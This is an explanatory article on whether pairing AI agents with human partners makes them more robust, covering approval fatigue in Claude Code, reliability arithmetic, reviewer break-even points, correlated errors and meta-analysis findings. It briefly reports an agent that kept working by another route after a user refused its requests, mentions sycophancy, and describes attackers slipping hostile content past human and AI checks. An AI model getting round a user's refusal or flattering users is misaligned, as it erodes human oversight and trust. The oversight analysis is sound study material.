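# Whether coupling an AI agent to a human partner improves or weakens robustness

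## What is a coupled human-AI pair, and what is robustness?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal. Many agents work with one particular person, who tells the agent what to do, approves its actions or does part of the task. Researchers disagree about whether relying on a person makes an agent more dependable or gives it one more way to fail. Engineers debated the same question about chemical plants and flight decks before modern AI, and it has come up again with agents that write software and run commands on people's computers.

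For most of its history, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. A user who reviews these requests can prevent serious damage. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case at the company where the agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing and selected a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the step, and an attentive user who saw the same request could have blocked it too.

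But dozens or hundreds of these requests arrive each day, and most are for harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention as they answer many requests for permission. In a test with planted dangerous commands, the company's paid testers stopped fewer than one in seven of them. Knowing the danger does not seem to help much, since *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found no link between awareness of security incidents and closer review.

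Even an attentive user may not know what they are approving. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the prompt does not show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session.

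In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the prompts on its individual and team plans with a classifier that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic sells the agent and gains when the agent runs longer without interruption, so its case for the change is not neutral. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The basic terms

The human partner is the person an agent works with and depends on for instructions, approval, information or joint action. The two are coupled when the agent's behaviour depends on what the partner does, and often the partner's behaviour depends on the agent too. Coupling comes in degrees. An agent that must wait for someone to click "approve" before it acts is tightly coupled to that person, while one that takes a single instruction in the evening and works until morning is loosely coupled.

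Robustness is how well a system keeps working under faults, unfamiliar conditions and attack. Reliability is narrower. It is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. An agent can be very reliable on the tasks its makers tested and still fail badly when a web page contains a hostile instruction. A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. The system that matters here is usually the human-AI pair, because a user's results depend on the supervisor's care as well as the agent's quality.

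"Robust" covers at least five properties, and much of the confusion about human partners comes from running them together.

Average accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right. A pair shows complementarity when it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is weaker and requires only that the pair do better than the human alone. Correlated errors and false overrides reduce these gains. Two judges' errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce, and a human who errs on the same cases as the AI adds little. A false override is a human decision that replaces a correct AI output with a wrong one.

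Worst-case behaviour means how severe the rare failures are. Suppose a user approves a thousand harmless commands and stops the one that would have wiped a database. Stopping that command barely changes average performance but greatly improves the worst case. The benefit disappears if automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, leads the user to approve that command too.

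Availability is the share of time in which the system can do its work at all. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a user cannot start a large task and walk away if every command triggers a prompt. If the user works 40 hours a week, an agent that needs constant approval is usable for only about 24% of the week, however good the underlying model is.

Adding a human partner can make an AI agent more or less resistant to attack. The person may notice that a money transfer makes no sense and refuse it. But an attacker can also fool the person, and the person may even be the attacker.

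Correctability is how easily someone can see that the agent is going wrong, and stop or redirect it. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) divides this into observability (users can see what the machine is doing and will do next) and directability (they can redirect it smoothly when they need to). A veto provides only limited correctability. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee described refusing several of an agent's requests, after which it continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

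Claude Code's change of default shows how these properties can change separately. Availability rose and, by Anthropic's figures, so did protection against dangerous commands. The company's tests did not measure whether users who see fewer steps can still steer the work.

### What the agent needs from the person

The tightest form of coupling in common use requires the user to approve each action before the agent continues, although one approval can cover more than one command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents such as Devin that ask the user to approve a whole plan. It also points out that file edits and plans come with previews or outlines, while the approval prompts that dominate in real products show a single line of raw command. This means users have the least information for the decisions they make most often.

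Under supervision by exception, the agent works by itself and needs the person only when something goes wrong or it gets stuck. Claude Code's new default is an example, since the agent returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The person's absence does no harm for most of the day, but when they are needed, the problem is already difficult and they have not been following the work.

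Other systems give advice and leave the final decision to a human. For example, a face-recognition system may advise a guard on whether someone matches the record, and the guard then grants or denies entry. Systems that only advise are barely agents by the definition above, but they still matter here because many experiments on human-AI pairs use them.

Joint action, physical or digital, requires more than a decision. The agent needs its partner to do part of the work at the right moment, as when two players share a kitchen in a cooking game or two vehicles pass a ball. An agent that has learned one partner's habits may work poorly with another, so researchers test for zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a partner the agent has never trained with.

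Nearly every agent needs someone to specify what is wanted, through instructions, demonstrations or feedback. An agent's principal is the person or organization whose wishes it is meant to serve. This is often the human partner, but not always. For example, a company's agent may take instructions from an employee even though it is meant to serve the company. An agent with no technical fault can still fail by competently carrying out a mistaken instruction. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, makes this worse because the AI's agreement looks like independent support for the user's mistake.

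One product can combine several of these. A coding agent may take a goal from its user, get approval for a plan, ask about some commands and request help when it is stuck. The user's absence causes different problems at each stage.

### How common one-to-one pairs are in research

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 54 experiments from 53 papers by how the team members depend on each other, whether they can swap roles, who leads and how they communicate. The most common team was one human with one AI, in 34 papers, followed by two humans with one AI, in seven. Five types of team account for 42 of the experiments.

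| Type of team, after Hughes and Habli | Members | How they work together | Roles | Leadership | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 2 | In sequence | Different | One member | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | 3 or more | All at once | Different | Shared | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 2 | Back and forth | Different | One member | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | 2 | Back and forth | Interchangeable | Shared | 4 |
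| Group equanimity | 3 or more | All at once | Interchangeable | Shared | 3 |

"Ad hoc" means that the team forms for one job and then disbands. "Forced", the important word for robustness, means that neither member can finish the task without the other, because one cannot perform all the actions or lacks information that the other holds. In an AI assistant team, by contrast, the human could do the whole task alone, and the AI is there to make the work better or faster. One experiment on forced dependency used the cooking game *Overcooked* and let each player reach only some of the steps, such as chopping or frying, so the team could not serve food if either player stopped.

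The AI in an assistant team may depend on its human just as completely, but the reason is that only the human has the authority to decide. A company can remove that rule by changing a setting, which is roughly what Anthropic did in August 2026, but changing a setting can't give an AI an ability it lacks.

These counts describe what researchers study under one label, and we can infer little from them about how people use AI at work. Hughes and Habli included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and most of the experiments were simulations or games. Humans managed others in 20 studies and AI systems did so in two, while AI systems advised in 32 and humans in four. The literature therefore covers people who judge an AI's suggestions much more than people who share a job with an agent that acts.

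### The two arguments

Supporters of coupling point out that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch what the other misses. The person also knows things about the situation that no training data contains, and as long as the agent needs the person, someone can still stop it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies. They argue that agents cope badly with inputs unlike their training data, and that in fields such as healthcare and aviation they must stay under supervision and hand complex or ambiguous decisions to human experts. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, adds that human control and automation are separate dimensions, so a designer can have a lot of both. Shneiderman thinks this combination is more likely to be reliable and safe.

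Opponents of coupling can grant that people catch some errors, but they argue that an agent which cannot act well without its partner inherits all of the partner's weaknesses. It stalls when the partner is away and lets errors through when the partner is tired. If the partner is mistaken, deceived or malicious, it does the wrong thing with the partner's approval. A better model does not fix this, because the person remains a single point of failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument about industrial operators. Anthropic makes a recent but more limited version in its case against asking users to approve each command a coding agent runs, since it still keeps the person available to step in.

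Both arguments can hold for the same pair, if the human partner makes the pair easier to correct but harder to keep running. They conflict on the factual question of whether a person who usually has little to do will notice the rare event that matters.

### From symbiosis to teammates

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership with "very close coupling" between person and computer. He had recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. Computers could take over that work, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. People would also handle "the very-low-probability situations" when these arose, since the combined probability of many unlikely events is often too large to ignore.

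Licklider's model for human-computer symbiosis was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. Licklider used this to illustrate a thriving partnership, but it also describes one in which either partner's failure brings down the other. He distinguished symbiosis from "humanly extended machines", which were systems that engineers had meant to automate fully, where the operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate.

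*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates everything possible. This leaves the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that this remaining job is close to unworkable.

Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for months may be a beginner again when they have to take over. By then, something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators got this by coming in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift, which nobody can do in an emergency. Monitoring is also hard to sustain, and Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm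 can alert the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer is there because it decides better and faster than people, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, so Bainbridge concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task".

Bainbridge's argument answers the hope that people will deal with the rare cases, but it applies only partly to coding agents. Her operators had too few events to respond to, while a developer who answers hundreds of prompts has too many, nearly all of them harmless. Her remark about logs applies to both. Managers made operators keep a log so that they would stay alert, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

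Bainbridge wanted to fix the operator's badly designed role rather than remove the operator, which leaves open that a better role could work. She expected people to stay in automated systems because full automation can cost too much and the public will not accept high-risk systems without them. She recommended practice on simulators, a period of manual control in each shift where possible, and automatic responses to failures too fast for anyone to handle.

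One proposal for a better role was to build machines that act like team members. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, listed what joint activity requires. Members must agree, often without saying so, to work together and to signal if they drop out. They must be able to predict and redirect one another, and they must maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. In the paper's example of a failure in aircraft automation, ice builds up on a wing and the automation compensates without alerting the crew. The crew learns of the trouble only when the system nears its limit, so they take over late and unprepared. Klein and colleagues judged that no automation available or foreseeable at the time could fully enter into such an agreement. Current agents can discuss a plan in ordinary language, which removes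 one of the obstacles they saw, but the agents may not keep to the plan.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the idea of the machine as a teammate. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that computers are never legally or morally responsible, and that the teammate metaphor tempts designers to copy people instead of using what computers do best. For example, one team built a rescue robot that sent its operators text messages about what its camera picked up, when a photograph would have given them more information faster. Shneiderman prefers "supertools" and "tele-bots", devices that a person controls, and cites the ten challenges as a warning.

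Critics answer that the standard examples of tools do not represent the complex, parallel work that the teammate idea was meant for, according to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024). A dishwasher, for example, does not have to renegotiate its goal halfway through its work. The two camps disagree less about authority. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) defends the teammate idea but still holds that an AI teammate should not take control from a human. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) reads Shneiderman's position as compatible with teammate language if people keep the final say.

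The practical difference for robustness is what the machine should do when the person falters. Klein and colleagues want an agent to model its partners well enough to recognise when one is having trouble. A supertool does not need to do this, and its designers must prevent the trouble through clear displays and reversible actions. So far, fewer experiments have tested the first idea than the word "team" suggests. Hughes and Habli calculate that 25 of their 54 experiments would no longer count as studies of teams if a team required an AI that is more than a tool and brings abilities of its own.

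## When does adding a fallible human help in theory?

Reliability engineers distinguish series arrangements, which work only if every part works, from parallel arrangements, which work as long as at least one part does. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the rules for both in its handbook on product reliability. The probability that a series arrangement works is the product of each part's probability of working, and the probability that a parallel arrangement fails is the product of each part's probability of failing.

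Suppose an agent is running 99% of the time and its human partner is available 95% of the time, which is more than someone working ordinary hours would be. If the agent cannot proceed without the person, the pair is available 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, of the time, which is worse than either alone. If either could finish the job without the other, the pair would be down only when both were, which is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, of the time.

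An approval prompt makes harmful commands less likely to run, but it does the same to useful ones. A useful command runs only if the agent proposes it and the person accepts it, so the two are in series and an error by either one stops the work. A harmful command runs only if the agent wrongly proposes it and the person wrongly accepts it, so the two are in parallel for preventing harm.

Long tasks are series arrangements too. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ if each step succeeds independently with probability p. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a hundred-step task without error about 37% of the time. The paper calls this an upper bound because real errors are correlated, but for a given error rate per step, errors that cluster in a few runs leave more runs error-free. Human checkpoints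 help if they catch a mistake before later steps build on it, but wrongful refusals also accumulate over a long task. If the user wrongly refuses 2% of good steps, a fifty-step task has only a 36% chance of avoiding a wrongful refusal.

NIST also describes a standby arrangement, in which the backup stays off until the main part fails. In its example, a space probe's computer has a 45% chance of lasting two years, and adding an identical spare that switches on when the first fails raises this to 81%. Running both computers from the start would give only about 70%, since both would be wearing out. Supervision by exception relies on the same idea, with the person as the spare. The calculation assumes that the spare does not deteriorate while it waits and that the switch always works, but Bainbridge's operators lost their skills while they waited, and their alarms could fail.

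Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes the parallel argument for laboratory safety. A benchmark had rated AI models unsafe for laboratory use because they spotted fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that a model should be judged together with the researcher it assists. If the researcher notices 80% of hazards and the AI notices 70%, both miss a hazard only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. An exhausted researcher who notices only half the hazards would miss 50% alone, but 15% with the AI.

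This calculation leaves out false alarms, which Radpour treats as mere friction. It also multiplies the two miss rates as if they were independent, although the paper calls shared errors the most dangerous case. Correcting either problem can reverse the result.

### The reviewer's break-even point

Consider a person who reviews an AI's outputs and can replace any of them. The AI is wrong on 5% of cases. The reviewer catches a share c of these errors and corrects them, but also makes false overrides on a share f of the correct outputs. The team's error rate is then

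0.05(1 − c) + 0.95f

The first term is the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds. With f = 2%, the second term is 1.9%, so the reviewer has to catch more than 38% of the AI's errors for the team to do better than the AI alone. In general, the reviewer helps only when c is greater than f(1 − e)/e, where e is the AI's error rate.

An AI with a 5% error rate gets 500 of 10,000 outputs wrong and 9,500 right. A human reviewer who makes 2% of the correct outputs wrong adds 190 errors, so they must fix more than 190 to reduce the total. If the AI's error rate is only 1%, the same reviewer adds 198 errors and has only 100 to fix, so the total rises even if they fix every one.

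| AI error rate | AI errors in 10,000 cases | Correct outputs spoiled at f = 2% | Share of errors the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | more than 18% |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | more than 38% |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | more than 98% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | impossible |

The result depends heavily on f. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a theoretical paper on paying people to check AI outputs, assumes that the reviewer either detects an error or accepts the AI's output. This rules out false overrides, so any effort by the reviewer improves the result. The assumption is reasonable when the reviewer can test an answer, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. It is much less reasonable for a medical image or a forecast, where the reviewer can only compare the AI's opinion with their own.

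The formula also counts all errors equally. Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors of an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, again with f = 2%. Over 10,000 outputs, the reviewer removes 50 errors and adds 198. This lowers accuracy, but the review is still worthwhile if each error removed would have done more than about four times as much harm as each one added. This condition is easy to meet with a coding agent, because a false override only stops a harmless command and loses the user a few minutes, while an error that gets through may destroy a database.

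*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when human review is worth its price. Let q be the probability that the AI has read a field correctly, r the probability that the field is wrong after review, k the price of a review and L the loss from an error. Review is worthwhile only if q < 1 − r − k/L. If a review costs $2 and leaves an error 0.5% of the time, a field that the AI has read with 99% confidence is worth reviewing when a mistake would cost $1,000, because the threshold is 99.3%. If a mistake would cost $100, the threshold drops to 97.5% and the company should accept the AI's reading. A single confidence threshold would therefore be wrong for most fields.

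The person does not have to review everything either. According to *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), handing a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that group, regardless of the model's overall accuracy. In the paper's environmental case study, the predicted break-even reviewer accuracy was 93.05%, and the measured value was between 90% and 95%.

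Selective review can help even in the hopeless case in the table. If the AI with a 1% error rate flags 1,000 of its 10,000 outputs as doubtful, and 60 of its 100 errors are among them, the error rate in that group is 6%. A reviewer with f = 2% then needs to catch only about a third of the group's errors to fix more than they introduce. But the other 40 errors go unreviewed, and the scheme works only if the AI's errors are concentrated among the outputs it flags.

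### What happens as the AI improves

If f, the share of correct outputs a reviewer spoils, stays the same while the AI gets better, every reviewer eventually lowers average accuracy. To remain useful, the reviewer has to become more cautious, so that f falls roughly in proportion to the AI's error rate. Someone who catches half of all errors can spoil up to 2.6% of correct outputs without lowering average accuracy when the AI's error rate is 5%, but only 0.5% when it is 1%, and about 0.05% when it is 0.1%.

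The human's catch rate is unlikely to stay constant either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have severe consequences, points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Checking very accurate output can therefore take more work than checking mediocre output. People also tend to use a better AI for more work. If the error rate falls to a fifth of what it was and the volume rises tenfold, there are twice as many errors to find and ten times as much to read.

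Keeping a human reviewer vigilant can become more expensive as the AI improves. In the model from *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, an employer pays only for accurate final output, and the cost of keeping the reviewer trying goes to infinity as the AI approaches perfection. When the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, careful checking can change the result in one case in 20. When it is wrong in 0.5%, checking can change the result in one case in 200, so the accuracy bonus has to be roughly ten times larger to justify the same effort. The paper also looks for payment schemes that avoid this problem, so its result is an argument against paying only for accuracy and does not show that vigilance is unaffordable.

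*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers choose their effort according to how good they think the AI is. A better model may therefore produce a smaller gain than expected, or none, if workers misjudge it and reduce their effort too much.

Evidence from when the AI was wrong on one case in ten is therefore a poor guide to whether the same reviewer helps now. A strong AI may still need supervision, because the break-even formula concerns average accuracy, not the worst case.

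### When both make the same mistake

The parallel formula needs a correction when errors are correlated. Let p and q be the error rates of the AI and the human. The probability that both are wrong on the same case is

P(both wrong) = pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The number φ (phi) is the correlation between the two sets of errors, and it is zero when they are independent. The formula doesn't depend on a model of psychology because it only rearranges the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events.

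If p = 5% and q = 10%, the joint failure rate is 0.5% when failures are independent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured φ = 0.41 between people and an AI model on safety-related judgements, a correlation that many researchers would call moderate. At that value, the joint failure rate is about 3.2%, more than six times as high.

Correlated errors affect the reviewer just as much. If errors were independent, a person who is right 90% of the time could catch 90% of the AI's errors. At φ = 0.41, the same person is also wrong on 64% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, so they can catch at most 36%. If they still spoil 2% of correct outputs, they would need to catch 38% of the AI's errors to break even, slightly more than they can.

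Applying the same correction to Radpour's laboratory example, with miss rates of 20% and 30%, raises joint failure from 6% to about 13.5%. The researcher is still better off than alone, but the gain falls by more than half. Redundancy holds up better here because Radpour counts only missed hazards as errors.

### Opportunity and risk

Even a low joint failure rate shows only that somebody had the right answer. The pair still has to use it.

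Shi and colleagues define opportunity as the share of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong, and risk as the share where the AI is right and the human is wrong. A judge who always picked the right answer when either partner had it would beat the AI by the opportunity and the human by the risk, so the most a pair can gain over its better member is the smaller of the two.

In the example with φ = 0.41, the human is right and the AI wrong in 1.8% of cases (the opportunity), while the AI is right and the human wrong in 6.8% (the risk). The AI alone is right 95% of the time. Always choosing the correct answer when the two disagree would raise the pair's accuracy to 96.8%, and always following the human would lower it to 90%. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would give 92.5%, which is the average of their separate accuracies and doesn't depend on the correlation.

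To beat the AI, the pair must be almost four times as likely to side with the human when the human is right as when the human is wrong, because the risk is almost four times the opportunity. No overall level of trust in the AI can achieve this, although people often describe the problem as trusting the AI the right amount. The pair needs information about who is right in each case.

Stated confidence is the obvious place to look for that information. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, adjustment and human-AI pairing. On average, even the best selection rule for each combination scored 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

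### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a problem remains even when both partners judge their own confidence perfectly.

Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. Each partner gives a probability that the answer is "yes", and these probabilities are calibrated, so "yes" is correct in exactly 70% of the cases to which a partner assigns 70%. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into one answer, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident. A rule counts as reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate partner, in any possible situation. Although this requirement is weak, the only rules that meet it always follow the same partner, except when the other is completely certain or in ties, where the choice does not matter.

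The proof constructs a situation in which any other rule fails. In a small version of it, a doctor and an AI each assess 12 patients, of whom nine are ill and three are healthy. The doctor cannot tell the three healthy patients from seven of the ill ones and gives all ten a 70% chance of illness. The AI can identify those seven as ill, but it cannot tell the three healthy patients from the other two ill ones and gives these five a 40% chance. Each is certain and correct about the remaining patients, so both are perfectly calibrated.

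Another rule is to follow whoever is more confident. The doctor gives each of the three healthy patients a 70% chance of being ill, and the AI gives each 40%. The doctor's estimate is further from 50%, so the rule wrongly classifies all three as ill. The doctor alone makes the same three mistakes. The AI alone makes two, because it classifies five patients as healthy and two of them are ill. If a second group of 12 is added with the roles swapped, the rule makes six mistakes in 24 cases, while the doctor and the AI would each make five alone. Averaging the probabilities fails in the same way.

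Yet the pair had enough information to get every patient right. Whenever one partner said 70% and the other said 40%, the patient was healthy. Anyone with records of past cases could have learned this, but neither partner's confidence reveals it. Calibration describes how often a partner is right across all the cases where it says 70%, whatever its colleague says.

The exception for complete certainty suggests a workable division of labour in which one partner decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. This makes f zero in the reviewer formula, so every error caught is a gain. Being 95% sure is not enough for the guarantee, because a partner who is 95% sure may be right far less often than that in cases where the two disagree.

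The theorem shows that each collaborative rule fails in some situation, but it doesn't establish how common such situations are. It also assumes that nobody knows how the partners' judgements are related. If their errors are independent, or if there are enough past cases to learn where each partner is stronger, collaboration can come with guarantees. Peng and colleagues also restrict the result to questions with two possible answers, scored by simple accuracy. Under squared error, which penalises a forecast more the further it is from the truth, averaging the probabilities does meet their standard of reliability.

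The past cases are hard to collect in practice. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* describes earlier theoretical work by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they do not explore enough. For example, a user who refuses a command usually doesn't learn what the command would have done.

### How much correlation is too much?

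Two papers from 2026 try to identify when collaboration helps, and in both the deciding factor is how correlated the partners' errors are. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) models each partner as receiving a noisy signal about the right answer, with confidence that depends on the signal's strength. It claims that a pair can outperform its better member if the correlation between their errors is below a critical value, and that above this value no rule based on their answers and confidence can make the pair better.

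For two partners with equal accuracy a, the formula gives a critical value of a²/(1 − a). This is 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 3.2 at 80%. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the formula sets no limit at 80%. A footnote restricts the formula to partners whose accuracy is close to chance. The paper's plain-English explanation nevertheless applies it to partners who are right 80% of the time. It gives them a limit of 0.8 and adds that nearly perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, but neither claim follows from the formula.

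The impossibility claim is doubtful too. If two equally good partners receive signals with normally distributed noise, averaging the signals cancels some of the noise unless the noise is identical. A rule that uses both confidence scores should therefore do at least slightly better than either partner alone whenever the correlation between their noise is below 1.

The paper's data are more persuasive than its theorem. In 4,000 pairings of people and AI models that labelled images, the pairs below the calculated threshold gained 4.2% on average over their better member, while those above it gained 0.3%, indistinguishable from zero. Gains also rose with the difference between partners in metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong, from 2.1% in the third of pairs with the smallest difference to 5.8% in the third with the largest. These results support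 the modest conclusion that highly correlated partners have little to offer each other and that it helps if at least one partner is less confident when it is likely to be wrong.

Guo and colleagues exclude discussion, in which two people or a person and an AI may reach an answer that neither had at the start. They also hold each partner's sensitivity fixed, so neither partner gets tired or learns.

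### When nobody knows how good the AI is

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a person who has to use an AI whose quality on the task is unknown, as is normal with a new model. The person can compare the AI's forecasts with their own as often as they like, but it may take months to find out which were right.

Byun and Wilder look for a rule that uses the AI's advice, never does worse than the person alone for any AI quality the person considers possible, and sometimes does better. They call this complementarity, but under the definitions used here it is augmentation, because the comparison is only with the human.

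If the person knew exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in them would help. When the person is unsure of that relationship, new information alone is not enough, but an improvement is guaranteed if the AI's forecasts track the truth to at least some minimum degree and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. The person can then adjust their own forecast slightly towards the part of the AI's forecast that theirs does not predict.

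When errors are positively correlated, a guarantee exists only if

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's judgements that is noise)

Here γ (gamma) is the largest amount by which the two partners' errors might vary together, and δ (delta) is the smallest amount by which the AI's forecasts might vary with the truth. If δ is 0.5, γ has to be below 0.1 when 20% of the variation in the person's judgements is noise, but can go up to 0.25 when half of it is.

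The worse the person performs, the more easily they can justify relying on the AI. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation, since the case for using the AI now comes from the human's weakness. This result is unwelcome for anyone who hopes that a pair will be robust because each partner covers for the other.

They then checked which case applies to real forecasts, using OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Instructions to correct for human errors or to reason differently made the correlation negative in only one case, when the model was told to take a contrarian view of the social science experiments (−0.34). The contrarian version was less accurate by itself than the original, but it gave the best combined forecasts, with a squared error about 6% below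 the best achievable from the human forecasts alone.

The model assumes a rational person who already knows how noisy their own judgements are and how closely the AI's errors could follow those judgements, but most users know neither.

### People who react and attackers who choose

In nearly all of these calculations, the human's error rate is fixed. But a person who reads the AI's answer first may miss ideas they would have had alone. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this effect in engineers who look for hazards in a design.

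In Siddique's example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and an AI finds 65%. If the engineer reviewed the AI's list and was still as good at finding what it missed, together they would find about 95%. Siddique assumes instead that the list narrows what the engineer considers, that the engineer spends most of the effort checking items already on it and doubts findings the AI did not make, and that managers cut the time available. Multiplied together, these effects reduce the engineer's chance of finding a hazard the AI missed from 85% to under 9%. The pair then finds 68% of hazards, 17 percentage points fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

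Siddique chose these values for illustration, so the 68% is not an estimate of real performance. In the model, a pair can do worse than its human member without anyone making a false override. By the model's formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards for this way of working to match the unaided engineer. (The paper prints 74%, which does not follow from the formula.) If the engineer finishes a list first and the AI then suggests additions, the result is 90%, so in this model the order of work matters more than the quality of the AI. However, the model leaves out false alarms, which can make a longer list of hazards worse.

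The formulas also assume that the correct answer is independent of the person. But when an agent is unsure what the person wants, the person's reply is evidence about the goal itself, so asking has a value that no error rate measures.

These calculations also fail against attackers, because a joint failure rate of 0.5% describes cases that arrive at random, and an attacker picks the cases. At that rate, someone who can try 200 different malicious requests has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past both partners, even if the attempts are independent. At the correlated rate of 3.2%, success is almost certain. An attacker who learns from each refusal needs fewer attempts.

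The theorems don't guarantee protection against an attacker who controls a web page or document that the agent reads. Peng and colleagues assume that the partners are calibrated, and Byun and Wilder assume that the AI's advice tracks the truth at least slightly. The attacker can make both assumptions false, and can do so only in the cases that matter, so the pair's past record looks as good as before.

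## Do human-AI pairs outperform the human or the AI alone?

In experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever partner was better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74 that measured the human, the AI and the pair. Those papers reported 370 results from 106 experiments, because many experiments had several conditions.

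The experiments scored performance in different ways, such as accuracy, error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within the groups, and the full formula adds a small correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points below the baseline.

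| Which results | Pair compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Better partner alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| All | Human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Decision tasks | Better partner alone | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | Better partner alone | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human stronger than AI | Better partner alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than human | Better partner alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
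| AI stronger than human | Human alone | 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

The average pair therefore showed augmentation but not complementarity. However, the average of −0.23 in comparisons with the better partner is a poor prediction for any particular pair. By the usual statistical measure, almost 98% of the variation among these comparisons reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance.

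Comparing the pair with the better partner is also a strict test. Vaccaro and colleagues could see both scores before picking the higher, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a system may not know whether the human or the AI is better. When the two scores are close, picking the higher also favours whichever partner was lucky.

### The task and the stronger partner

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a hotel review was fake. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. Pairs showed a loss on decision tasks and an apparent gain on creation tasks, and the difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The gain itself was not significant, since its confidence interval includes zero, and it was based on only 34 results. The press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), went further and described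 pairs as often better than either partner alone at creative work.

The results depended more on which partner was better alone. The pair usually outperformed both partners when the human was stronger. When the AI was stronger, the pair usually did worse than the AI but still much better than the human.

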